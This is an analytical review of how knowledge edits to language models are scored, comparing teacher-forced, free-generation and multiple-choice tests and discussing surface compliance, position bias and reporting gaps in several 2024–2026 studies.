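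Fine-tuned models don't always run on past the answer. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then had the model answer 500 of the edited prompts freely. They cut each output at the first full stop or line break and required an exact match, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, so an answer that repeated the name before the first full stop would fail. Three fine-tuning editors, including their own, scored at least 0.996, almost exactly the same as under teacher forcing. AlphaEdit's score fell from 0.803 under teacher forcing to 0.666 when the model answered freely.

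The prompts may be part of the reason. A model naturally writes a full stop after completing one of CounterFact's unfinished sentences, but a bare question gives it no such cue. The difference could also come from the training, since the three editors train on all the edits together in small batches, whereas FT-M trained on each edit alone.

### A thousand edits in one model

*The Mirage of Model Editing* also applies 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence. Average reliability is 0.093 under the question-answering settings. The paper describes this average as excluding FT-M, but its figures average to 0.093 only with FT-M included. FT-M averages 0.405 across the three models, and the other editors together average less than 0.03. The same runs average about 0.38 under the editing settings, so the choice of score still matters a great deal. For example, WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat scores 0.802 under one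 group of settings and 0.195 under the other.

These low scores are even weaker evidence about the old answers than the single-edit results are. After 1,000 edits with FT-M, Llama-3-8b had a locality of 0.004, so it had lost nearly all its answers to unrelated questions too. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave MEMIT five batches of 20 edits. The score on the first batch started high and fell as later batches were added. Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best when it made all its edits at once, but hurt FT-M. No batch size brought any editor above 0.3 after 1,000 edits.

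### When the score decides which editor wins

People could still use an inflated score to choose between editors if it inflated every editor's results equally. Pohl and colleagues tested whether the rankings of editors stay the same when the score changes. They used 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and made edits in batches of 16 to GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL.

Two of their editors, MEMIT and LoRA, change how the model computes its answers. LoRA does so by training small additions to the weight matrices. The remaining two put the new facts in the prompt and leave the model alone. The in-context editor includes every fact in the batch, and the context-retriever looks up the four facts closest to the question. For free generation, Pohl and colleagues counted an answer as right if the target appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. On CounterFact, GPT-J scored as follows:

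| Score | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context | Context-retriever | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability comparison | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.614 |
| Teacher-forced token accuracy | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.095 |
| Target appears in the output | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under the probability comparison, the score its developers chose for this dataset. It ranks third under string matching and last under token accuracy. MEMIT's ranks are the same on GPT2-XL.

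This doesn't necessarily mean that the comparison overrates MEMIT's edits. An unedited model should rarely prefer a false target, so its score of 0.614 implies that these figures also include questions about neighbouring subjects, where the model should still prefer the old answer. Some of MEMIT's lead may come from leaving those answers unchanged, but a single score that combines edited and unedited facts can't show how much.

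The rankings agreed in most other cases. On RippleEdits, however, a dataset that tests how an edit affects related facts, the unedited model ranked below every editor under token accuracy but above them all under string matching. RippleEdits includes some questions about facts that should stay the same, and the unedited model gets all of these right by design, so a string-matching score on this dataset can favor leaving the model unedited.

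String matching also produces accidental successes. Pohl and colleagues had people read 200 examples of GPT-J's output and judge whether the first answer in each was right. They chose 150 of these examples because, for at least one editing method, the expected answer appeared only in the second half of the 64-token output. One prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the expected answer was Rome. The output described his time in the Italian parliament and the offices he held, then mentioned that he was born in Rome. String matching counted this as a success, although the output didn't state that he worked there.

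False matches became more common once outputs grew beyond about 30 tokens. They also affected the ranking. On GPT-J, the context-retriever gained on the in-context editor as outputs got longer, probably because it produced more accidental matches. Longer outputs thus make a judge more likely to reject an answer but a loose string match more likely to accept it.

Using a language model as a judge improves on string matching only if the model is accurate enough. With outputs of 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters on 88 to 92 percent of answers, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed on 90 to 96 percent, but the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed on only 63 to 76 percent. The sample is small, and both edited models are old and weak by current standards, so these figures may not carry over to the models people edit now.

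### What papers reported in 2026

Practice has only partly changed. According to Liu and colleagues, teacher-forced token match and the probability comparison were still the two common ways of measuring locality in January 2026. Kwon and colleagues use the same two scores for the edits themselves. Their only score for edits that checks whether generated answers are correct is portability, which tests whether the model can apply an edited fact elsewhere.

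Some papers don't make clear which score they used. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that chooses which layers to change for each fact. On ZsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the paper reports a reliability of 1.00 for single edits and 0.91 after 1,000 edits. It defines reliability as the share of edits for which the model's output equals the target, but doesn't state whether the model generated that output freely.

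Their standard deviations help to settle the matter. For single edits they averaged over 1,000 separate runs, each with a different fact. One of the editors they compare, SimIE, has a mean reliability of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.28. If each edit had scored either 0 or 1, a mean of 0.75 would require a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.43.$$

The smaller value means many edits must have received partial credit, so the score was almost certainly token accuracy, despite the definition. It was probably also measured under teacher forcing, because Eskandar and colleagues built their method on EasyEdit, an open-source library of editors and tests, and Kwon and colleagues describe token accuracy under teacher forcing as EasyEdit's convention. When papers share a library, a scoring choice can easily persist from one to the next without anyone defending it.

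Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that teacher forcing can overestimate success, but they keep it for their main results and put the free-generation test in an appendix.

Jung and colleagues go further and report both scores side by side, then use free generation for most of their other analyses. They edited facts one after another and tested the final model. On MQuAKE, a dataset designed for questions that combine several facts, AlphaEdit and their own editor, GLIME, had these reliability scores:

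| Model | Editor | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 0.986 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GLIME | 0.958 | 0.772 |

On Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit is slightly ahead under teacher forcing but 57 points behind under free generation. Anyone choosing an editor by the teacher-forcing scores would probably pick the wrong one.

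But this test doesn't isolate the effect of teacher forcing, because the metric also changes, from token accuracy to a loose string match. A loose match can even give a broken model a higher score. FT-L, a fine-tuning editor, almost completely failed on Qwen2.5 with a teacher-forced score of 0.057, but it scored 0.140 under free generation.

AlphaEdit's score of 0.201 is also odd because the same model scored 0.389 on rewordings of the edited prompts. An edit should not work better on a paraphrase than on the prompt used to make it, so the prompt format probably caused some of the drop from 0.986. The original prompts are unfinished sentences and the rewordings are questions, which a chat model may answer more easily within the 16-token limit.

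## The multiple-choice test and what it found

Gu and colleagues built a test, the Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Question (SA-MCQ), that shows the model the old answer and the edit target together. None of the scores covered so far does this.

### How the test works

The edited model gets the question with the old answer as option A and the edit target as option B. For 14 Irene, A is "Aubert" and B is "John Russell Hind". The prompt instructs the model to pick the option that best answers the question, using its own knowledge and any information supplied, and to reply with only the letter. The prompt has a slot for a background passage, which is empty in all the results below.

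The test has two versions. The first offers two options, and the model has to choose one. The second adds a third option, "I am uncertain / not sure", which the model may choose only if it is truly uncertain. If an edit leaves the model undecided, the first version would still record a choice for one side, but the second could record the uncertainty.

Gu and colleagues used 1,000 questions from ZsRE and took the old answers from the unedited model instead of from the dataset. To filter out unstable answers, they had the model write short passages supporting each answer, gave the passages back to it and repeated the question. They kept the question only if the answer stayed the same. This check is fairly weak because the passages favored the original answer, but it should remove some answers that were little more than guesses.

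They then made the edits one after another in a single model, using AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit. They left out GRACE and WISE because those editors store new facts outside the original weights, and the study is about whether the weights themselves have changed. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and excluded GPT-J because it was too poor at following instructions in the prompt.

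### Why the model replies with a letter

The editing loss raises the probability of the target's own tokens after the question. All the scores in the literature depend on those same tokens in one way or another. In the multiple-choice test the target's tokens are already in the prompt, and the model has to produce something else. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models handle this format, gives the usual scoring rule. With two options it is

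$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,\,B\}} P_{\theta'}(\ell \mid x, \text{options})$$

where $\hat{\ell}$ is the letter that counts as the model's choice. Neither letter appears in the editing loss. An edit that did nothing except make "John Russell Hind" the most likely text after the 14 Irene question could do very well on the usual scores, but it would give the model no reason to prefer "B" to "A".

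Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) argued for letter replies in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* before anyone applied them to editing. The common practice then was to score the text of each candidate answer separately after the question. They objected that this confuses how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of language. A correct quotation from *Macbeth* can score lower than a wrong one because its wording is unusual. Scoring the answers separately also prevents the model from comparing them. The CounterFact comparison and the likelihood margin both score answers this way, and editing makes the confusion worse because it raises the probability of one particular wording.

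A letter is only useful if the model connects it with the answer beside it, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding. Some of the models they tested were bad at it. GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, answered "A" to one of their questions when A stood for pizza, and still answered "A" after they reordered the options so that A stood for French beans.

More recent models seem to settle on an answer first and then look up its letter, as the editing test requires. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the choice of unedited Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B models from their internal states at different points in the prompt. Just after the last option, the classifiers could already identify which option had won. To find out whether this was a choice of letter or of content, Wong and colleagues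 shuffled the letters and left the answers where they were. The early states still predicted the position of the winning answer but no longer predicted its letter. The classifiers could read the letter only later, close to where the model had to reply.

Having the model answer with a letter removes only the direct advantage. An edit can still affect the choice by changing how the model processes "14 Irene" or the two names, as a good edit should.

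One-letter replies are also quick to generate. Gu and colleagues needed 0.88 minutes for the multiple-choice test and 1.65 minutes for the likelihood margin, which requires a separate run for each of the two answers. Running the LLM judge one request at a time would have taken them 651 minutes, about 740 times as long as the multiple-choice test.

### Surface compliance and surface failure

Gu and colleagues define surface compliance as the case where an edited model writes the edit target in free generation, scored by exact match, but does not select it in the multiple-choice test. In their example, the question is which fictional universe Superman belongs to. The unedited model answers "New Gods". After the edit, it writes "DC Universe", the edit target, but still picks "New Gods" when it has to choose between the two.

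The converse, surface failure, is selecting the target without being able to write it. Every edit therefore falls into one of four groups:

| | Selects the target | Does not select the target |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the target | success on both tests | surface compliance |
| Does not write the target | surface failure | failure on both tests |

Because the definition relies on exact match, an edited model that writes only "Hind" has not produced the target and can't count as surface-compliant, even if it then chooses "Aubert".

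### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

After 1,000 edits, Gu and colleagues found the following. All columns except the likelihood margin are percentages.

| Editor | Teacher-forced token accuracy | Exact match | LLM judge | Likelihood margin | Target selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.74 | 18.1 | 34.0 | – | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 14.40 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 8.17 | 41.9 |
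| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 2.95 | 37.3 |

The paper doesn't specify which version of the test produced the selection rates, but it was probably the two-option version, since the paper plots the same condition for that version. If so, the model chose the old answer whenever it didn't select the target. After 1,000 edits with RLEdit, it would have chosen the old answer on 58.1 percent of the questions.

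The unedited model already selects the target a third of the time. Comparing the edited models with it gives the gain from editing under each score, in percentage points:

| Editor | Teacher-forced token accuracy | Exact match | LLM judge | Target selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 50.4 | 59.9 | 50.4 | 45.7 |
| RLEdit | 47.9 | 54.4 | 24.9 | 8.2 |
| UltraEdit | 44.1 | 40.4 | 22.6 | 3.6 |

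The gap is very large for RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit gains 54.4 points by exact match but only 8.2 by selection, and UltraEdit gains 40.4 by exact match but only 3.6 by selection. A rough calculation that treats the two runs as independent samples suggests that, with 1,000 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points either way, so UltraEdit may not have changed the model's choices overall. UltraEdit is the authors' own editor, so they had no obvious interest in finding this result.

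AlphaEdit's gain falls less than RLEdit's or UltraEdit's, from 59.9 points under exact match to 45.7 under selection. Much of this fall occurs because the unedited model scores higher under selection, leaving only 66.3 points to gain instead of 81.9. AlphaEdit achieved 73 percent of the available gain under exact match and 69 percent under selection. That share fell from 66 to 12 percent for RLEdit and from 49 to 5 percent for UltraEdit.

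Gu and colleagues call surface compliance pervasive and conclude that existing scores severely overestimate editing. On these figures, that description fits two of the three editors. The third changed the model's multiple-choice answers nearly as much as its written answers.

The size of the gap also depends on which conventional score is used. The paper compares the selection rate with the average of the other three percentages, which for RLEdit is 75.0, about 33 points above its selection rate. But that average includes teacher forcing, the most lenient of the three. The judge's score is a fairer comparison because the unedited model scores almost the same under the judge (34.0) as under selection (33.7). By that comparison, the gap is 17 points for RLEdit, 19 for UltraEdit and 5 for AlphaEdit. The judge's scores alone would have shown that RLEdit and UltraEdit were far behind.

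All five scores rank the three editors in the same order, but the multiple-choice test changes the gaps between them. The best and worst editors are 6 points apart under teacher forcing and 42 points apart under selection.

It is unclear why AlphaEdit does so much better. One possible reason is that the editors change different layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and in these experiments AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. In the models that Wong and colleagues studied, the winning option became readable in the middle layers. An early change could affect how the model compares the two names, whereas some of the later changes may come after the model has selected one but still in time to alter its output. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the editors differ in many other ways.

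### How many edits are surface-compliant

It is tempting to subtract RLEdit's selection rate from its exact-match score and conclude that 30.6 percent of its edits are surface-compliant. The subtraction gives only a minimum, because the two groups of mismatched edits cancel out in the averages. Let $g$ be the share of questions on which the model writes the target, $s$ the share on which it selects the target, $c$ the share that is surface-compliant and $f$ the share with surface failure. Both $g$ and $s$ include the edits that succeed on both tests, so

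$$g - s = c - f.$$

A gap of 30.6 points could come from 30.6 percent surface compliance and no surface failure, or from more of both. The limits follow from the four groups in the table above. Surface-compliant edits are a subset of those where the model writes the target and also a subset of those where it doesn't select the target. Since $f$ can't be negative, this gives

$$\max(0,\; g - s) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min(g,\; 1 - s).$$

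For RLEdit, with $g = 0.725$ and $s = 0.419$, the two extremes look like this:

| Group | At the lowest possible surface compliance | At the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success on both tests | 41.9% | 14.4% |
| Surface compliance | 30.6% | 58.1% |
| Surface failure | 0% | 27.5% |
| Failure on both tests | 27.5% | 0% |

Both columns have exactly the same averages. For RLEdit, surface compliance makes up somewhere between 42 and 80 percent of the edits that pass exact match.

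The averages imply that between 21.2 and 58.5 percent of all UltraEdit edits are surface-compliant. The upper bound would include every edit that passes exact match. For AlphaEdit, the range is 0 to 20.6 percent. The lower bound is 0 because AlphaEdit's selection rate is slightly above its exact-match score, and the upper bound would be about a quarter of the edits that pass exact match.

These ranges hold only if both scores cover the same questions, and the paper is contradictory about this. According to an appendix, most of the multiple-choice experiments used only cases of surface failure, but a figure caption refers to cases of surface compliance. A count of edits in each of the four groups would settle the matter. The data for it must have been available, but the paper doesn't include one.

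By the same arithmetic, even before editing, the model selects the target but does not write it on at least 15.6 percent of the questions. Most ZsRE targets are true, and a right answer is often easier to recognise than to recall.

### When the model can answer "uncertain"

Gu and colleagues report that when the model could also answer "uncertain", it did so markedly more often after editing with RLEdit and UltraEdit. They show this in a chart without giving percentages. They also write that the model selected the target less often after editing with these two methods than before, but the selection rates they print are slightly higher after editing. Both can be true if the written claim refers to the three-option version, where the model can choose "uncertain" instead of the target.

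The authors interpret the rise as damage to the model's stability. It could also mean that the edits weakened the old answer without replacing it with the target. For someone who only wants the model to stop answering "Aubert", that would be a partial success. The two explanations would produce different patterns across questions. If the edits weakened the old answer, the new "uncertain" replies should come mainly from questions on which the unedited model chose the old answer. If the edits did general damage, many should come from questions on which the unedited model had already chosen the target.

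Gu and colleagues charted how choices on individual questions changed. After AlphaEdit, many choices moved from the old answer or "uncertain" to the target. RLEdit and UltraEdit produced few such moves.

### Large likelihood margins with few changed choices

An edited model can strongly favor the target when writing an answer but often fail to select it when given both answers as options. RLEdit's likelihood margin, the log-probability of the target minus that of the old answer, averages 8.17. Assuming natural logarithms, the edited model is typically about 3,500 times as likely to write the target as the old answer (this is a geometric mean, since the average is taken over logarithms). Because the target's probability cannot exceed one, the typical probability that the model writes the old answer after the question alone is below 1 in 3,500. Yet when given both answers as options, the same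 model selects the target on only 41.9 percent of questions.

RLEdit's margin is also large on reworded questions, averaging 6.65, or roughly 770 to 1. Rewording the question is evidently a much milder change than adding the two options to it. AlphaEdit's margins are 14.40 on the original questions and 10.94 on the rewordings. UltraEdit's are much smaller, at 2.95 and 0.99, so on a rewording the target is typically less than three times as likely as the old answer.

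A few questions with very large margins can raise the average margin even if the old answer still leads on many others, and the paper doesn't report the share of questions on which the new answer leads. The margin also depends on the length of the answers, because it sums log-probabilities without averaging them per token. Even so, a user who saw a margin of 8.17 would reasonably expect the model to prefer the new answer, and on most of these questions it apparently didn't.

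Gu and colleagues use a related measure for side effects, which is how much editing changes the log-probability of the unedited model's answer to an unrelated question, in either direction. The average change is 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. The editor that changed the model's choices most also disturbed unrelated answers most. The judge's scores indicate much less harm. AlphaEdit's score on unrelated questions fell only from 44.4 to 42.1 percent. Part of this difference may come from a change in style. If editing makes the model answer more briefly, its former full-sentence answers become much less probable even when the facts in them are unchanged.

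But style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. As the number of edits rose to 20,000, AlphaEdit did steadily worse on general benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. That decline matters to anyone choosing AlphaEdit for its high selection rate.

### Results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

For the second model, Gu and colleagues print every score except the selection rates, which appear only as bars in a chart:

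| Editor | Teacher-forced token accuracy | Exact match | LLM judge | Likelihood margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 41.92 | 13.15 | 22.89 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 90.63 | 63.98 | 53.73 | 3.41 |
| RLEdit | 86.03 | 42.86 | 41.22 | 3.39 |
| UltraEdit | 74.20 | 23.29 | 31.33 | −7.28 |

The bounds on surface compliance therefore can't be calculated for Qwen, but the conventional scores already differ widely. UltraEdit gains 32.3 points under teacher forcing, 10.1 by exact match and 8.4 according to the judge. Its margin is negative, meaning the old answer is still more likely than the target, typically by a factor of about 1,450, even after the question used for the edit. Token accuracy can still reach 74 percent because it gives partial credit for the later tokens of each name. Most of UltraEdit's edits to Qwen failed, and this is clear without a multiple-choice test.

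AlphaEdit and RLEdit have almost identical average margins on Qwen, but AlphaEdit's exact-match score is 21 points higher, so the average margin is a poor guide even to what the model writes. AlphaEdit also did more damage on Qwen than on Llama. The judge's score on unrelated questions fell from 34.5 to 23.8 percent, and the average change in log-probability was 14.48.

### A four-option test on false targets

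Jung and colleagues ran a similar test on MQuAKE, also after editing facts one after another. Their version has four options: the old answer, the edit target, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". For the edit that moves the birthplace of jazz to Indonesia, the old answer is the United States of America and the unrelated answer is jazz. The model replies freely, and the tester checks whether the reply identifies the right option.

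With AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the target in 43.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions, 17 points below its score in free generation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the target in 19.2 percent, about as often as it wrote the target in free generation. With GLIME, Llama picked the target in 63.3 percent of the questions and Qwen in 47.5 percent, about 20 and 30 points below their scores in free generation.

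AlphaEdit scores far lower here than the 79.4 percent that Gu and colleagues found, but its gain over the unedited model may be similar. In Gu and colleagues' study, the unedited model already chose the target a third of the time. MQuAKE's targets are false, so an unedited model should rarely choose them. Jung and colleagues give no multiple-choice score for the unedited model, but if it is close to zero, AlphaEdit's 43.4 percent on Llama is about as large a gain as the 45.7 points it achieved on ZsRE. But after AlphaEdit, the model still chose the old answer on a substantial share of the questions.

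Their study also covers the editors that Gu and colleagues left out. GRACE and WISE both scored 1 percent or less on the multiple-choice test with either model. Most replies after GRACE edits were the old answer, as expected, since even a short added instruction disables most of these edits. When tested immediately after each edit, WISE wrote the target accurately but still did poorly on multiple choice, perhaps because it sent the longer prompt to the unedited copy of its matrix.

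This last result helps distinguish shallow edits from those damaged by later edits. For WISE, the gap between writing the target and choosing it existed before any later edit could have caused it. The evidence for AlphaEdit is similar. When Jung and colleagues tested a model after 1,000 edits and sorted the results by the age of the edit, free generation was good for the most recent 200 and much worse for the oldest 200, but multiple-choice performance stayed at around 40 percent for edits of nearly every age. Damage from later edits would have affected the oldest edits most, so it probably isn't the main reason the model failed to choose the target.

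The widest gap in Jung and colleagues' paper comes from a variant of GLIME. The full editor trains on pairs of better and worse chat responses alongside the edits, to preserve the model's general behaviour. Without the chat pairs, the model still wrote the target on 82.6 percent of the edited prompts, almost as many as with the full editor, but its multiple-choice score dropped from 63.3 to 1.4 percent. Both versions change layers 4 to 8, so editing early layers is not enough to change what a model chooses. The 1.4 percent score is also far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Either the model nearly always chose another option, or it stopped replying with an option and wrote out an answer instead. They don't break down this variant's replies, so we can't tell which.

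## How far the multiple-choice result can be trusted

An edit may have changed a model's stored fact even if the edited model picks "Aubert" over "John Russell Hind". The choice of letter may also depend on the order of the options, on which questions the tester included, or on whether the edit carries over to a list of options at all. These possibilities matter most for RLEdit and UltraEdit, which barely changed the choices of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

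### The old answer is always option A

In the prompt that Gu and colleagues print, the old answer is always A and the target is always B. Suppose a model has no preference between the two names but picks the first option 65 percent of the time. It would select the target on 35 percent of the questions, close to the unedited model's 33.7 percent.

Swapping the options separates the two explanations. If $s_A$ is the target selection rate with the target at A and $s_B$ the rate with the target at B, then

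$$\text{preference for the target} = \frac{s_A + s_B}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of position} = s_A - s_B.$$

The indifferent model would score 65 and 35 percent, which gives an average of 50 and a gap of 30 points. Gu and colleagues ran this check on the unedited Llama model with three wordings of the prompt. The table gives the mean target selection rate, in percent, and its standard deviation across the wordings:

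| Version | Target first | Old answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 40.7 ± 2.3 | 38.4 ± 3.0 |
| With "uncertain" | 50.0 ± 2.7 | 51.3 ± 1.2 |

The gaps are 2.3 points and −1.3 points, no larger than the variation between wordings. In the two-option version, the unedited model picked the old answer about 60 percent of the time in either order, so a general lean towards A does not explain its choices. But these are averages, so the model could still have always picked A on some questions and always picked B on about as many others.

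In the second row, the target's share rises by 9 to 13 points, even though an extra option should only take choices away from the other two. Perhaps Gu and colleagues left the "uncertain" replies out of the total. If so, the model was evenly split on the questions where it picked a name.

They report no such check for the edited models, which is a more serious omission. A thousand edits could easily create a preference for one answer letter that the original model did not have. RLEdit's selection rate of 41.9 percent was measured with the target at B. With the target at A, the rate could in principle be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the average over both orders could be anything from 21 to 71 percent. For the average to be 50 percent, the rate with the target at A would have to be 58.1 percent, about 16 points higher than with the target at B.

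Another experiment in the same paper partly answers this worry. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the target, the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit selected it on 89 percent of the questions, the same rate as the unedited model, so they could evidently still read the options and answer with a letter. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) also reports that a cautiously tuned LoRA editor left multiple-choice accuracy intact after 1,000 edits.

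But the order of the options has little influence when a passage gives the answer. A mild position bias would show mainly when the model is undecided, and the results with irrelevant passages suggest that the models often were. Adding text on an unrelated subject, such as a Scottish country house, cut the target selection rate from 33.7 to 17.6 percent for the unedited model and from 41.9 to 21.9 percent for RLEdit. AlphaEdit's rate fell only from 79.4 to 69.4 percent. Such text gives no reason to choose "Aubert", so the distraction may have pushed the models towards the first option. Swapping the order of the options in this condition would test that.

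### Position effects in current models

Gu and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) for the problem of option order. Later studies confirm the problem but disagree about its direction. In *SCOPE* (2025), Llama models tended to pick the first option, which would count against the target in Gu and colleagues' layout. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D instead. When models write multiple-choice questions themselves, Llama models tend to put the correct answer at A and Qwen3 models at B, according to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026). If they favor the same positions when answering questions, a fixed order could make an edit look worse on one model and better on another.

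The most recent evidence on how model size affects position bias comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran the MMLU exam questions four times, with the correct answer at a different letter each time, and compared scores at the best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the gap was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.3 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's gap to 56.9. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, such as 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, had a gap of 8.1. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models. The editing test has neither advantage, because it asks a small model for a single letter without step-by-step reasoning.

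RLEdit would need a position effect more than twice as large as Qwen3-8B's to reach an average of 50 percent. That seems unlikely, but exam questions are an imperfect guide because an edit makes two answers compete and probably produces more near-ties. Position could easily account for a few points, which matters for UltraEdit because its rate is only 3.6 points above the unedited model's.

The way the tester reads the reply can also bias the result. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that checking only the first token makes instruction-tuned models' choices look less consistent than they are. A model may start with a few words of explanation, or give no letter at all. If the tester counts only the B's, every unusable reply is treated as the old answer. Gu and colleagues don't report how many replies were unusable. In the four-option test of Jung and colleagues, three editors (FT-L, R-ROME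 and MEMIT) scored 0.000 on both models, although random guessing would give 0.25. The models they edited also did very badly on everything else, so the zeros probably reflect a general breakdown more than a preference for the old answer.

### Which questions the selection rates come from

The paper also has some reporting problems, which remain in the version that Gu and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

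The order check may explain why they describe a fall in the selection rates of RLEdit and UltraEdit when the figures they print show a rise. The unedited model's rate was about 50 percent when "uncertain" was an option, so the edited models may have fallen below it in that version. If so, whether the rate rises or falls after editing depends on whether the model can answer "uncertain".

They also describe the questions as cases of surface failure in one place and of surface compliance in another. Neither description can be literally true, because by definition the model's rate of selecting the target would have to be 100 percent for surface failure and 0 percent for surface compliance.

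Perhaps the authors use the terms loosely, for edits that failed or passed exact match. The percentages allow a rough check. RLEdit failed exact match on 275 of the 1,000 edits, and no whole number out of 275 rounds to 41.9 percent (115 gives 41.8 and 116 gives 42.2), so that figure can't be a share of the failed edits. The paper gives five selection rates for each editor after the first round of editing, one without a passage and four with different kinds of passage. All 15 rates could be shares of the edits that passed exact match, which numbered 780 for AlphaEdit, 725 for RLEdit and 585 for UltraEdit. If the rates came from all 1,000 questions, the chance that all 15 would fit these totals is about 1 in 250.

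This evidence is circumstantial, but if the inference is correct, the share of surface-compliant edits no longer needs estimating from bounds. Among the edits that passed exact match, it would be 20.6 percent for AlphaEdit, 58.1 percent for RLEdit and 62.7 percent for UltraEdit. These figures would strongly support the main finding, but the comparison with the unedited model would be much weaker, because a single baseline can't cover the same questions as three different sets of edits.

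Some questions may also offer two versions of the same answer, in which case picking A would not be a failure. Gu and colleagues describe the old answer and the target as distinct in every example, but the unedited model, which supplied the old answers, matched the target exactly on 18.1 percent of the questions. It must have answered those questions differently when it supplied the old answers, perhaps because the prompts differed. The LLM judge accepted 34.0 percent of the unedited model's answers as agreeing with the target. If the old answers resemble those outputs, up to a third of the questions may have this problem. The automatic filter they describe would not catch such pairs, because it checks only that each passage supports its own answer.

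### When an edit holds in one format only

Even with perfect reporting and a balanced order, an edit could work for open questions but fail when the model chooses from a list of options. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, edited ten models and found that accuracy was higher on the editing prompt than on rewordings. Successfully edited models also tended to become underconfident on the rewordings, giving their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justified. They suggest that nothing drives an editing method to keep raising the target's probability once the target is far enough ahead of the alternatives.

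A narrow lead is a real change, but a new format can easily reverse it. This could explain UltraEdit's results, since its average likelihood margin fell to 0.99 on reworded questions. It explains RLEdit's results less well, because its margin was still 6.65.

Naming the old answer in the prompt can make an edited model give that answer again. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that edits made with MEMIT succeeded 90.9 percent of the time without added text, but only 46.4 percent of the time when text containing the old answer came before the prompt. An edit counted as successful only if the output included the target and left out the old answer, so some of the drop may come from models repeating the old answer from the added text. The multiple-choice test names both answers and so cues both, but the cue for the old answer may be stronger if ordinary training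 linked that answer to the subject in many contexts and the edit linked the target to the subject in only one.

Whether this is an objection depends on the claim. If a user needs the model to prefer Hind even when someone mentions Aubert, a wrong choice is a failure whatever caused it. But Gu and colleagues conclude that the editors did not overwrite the model's internal beliefs. A wrong letter can't establish that, because an edit that changed the stored fact for some kinds of prompt and left the old answer in place for others could produce the same wrong letter.

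The evidence also comes from only one dataset and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues give computing limits as the reason, and RLEdit alone needed almost 80 gigabytes of graphics memory for an 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models may be better at applying an edit across formats, or their old answers may be harder to displace.

### An independent check

Huang, Chen and colleagues tested the same idea in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), with different questions and mostly different editors. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, contains more than 6,000 factual errors made by Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They kept only questions that the model answered wrongly, so each model scores zero on the original questions before editing. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, LoRA, two other forms of fine-tuning and in-context editing.

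One question asks for the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. The target is El Cerro del Aripo, but Llama-3-8B originally gave the made-up name "Pierreport Hill". The multiple-choice version offers Mount Kilimanjaro, Mount Everest, the target and the old answer. The target is C in this example and A in another, so its letter varies. Two yes-or-no questions ask whether the target is correct and whether the old answer is correct. The right replies are "yes" and "no", so a model that always replies "yes" would get only the first one right.

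The unedited models already got some of these questions right, although they had failed every original question, so the formats gave different results even before any edit. Every editing method except in-context editing improved the scores only slightly or made them worse. GRACE was among the best at answering the original question, yet it scored below the unedited model on every other type of question, including multiple choice and both kinds of yes-or-no question. LoRA also did well on the original questions, but its scores fell on some of the other types.

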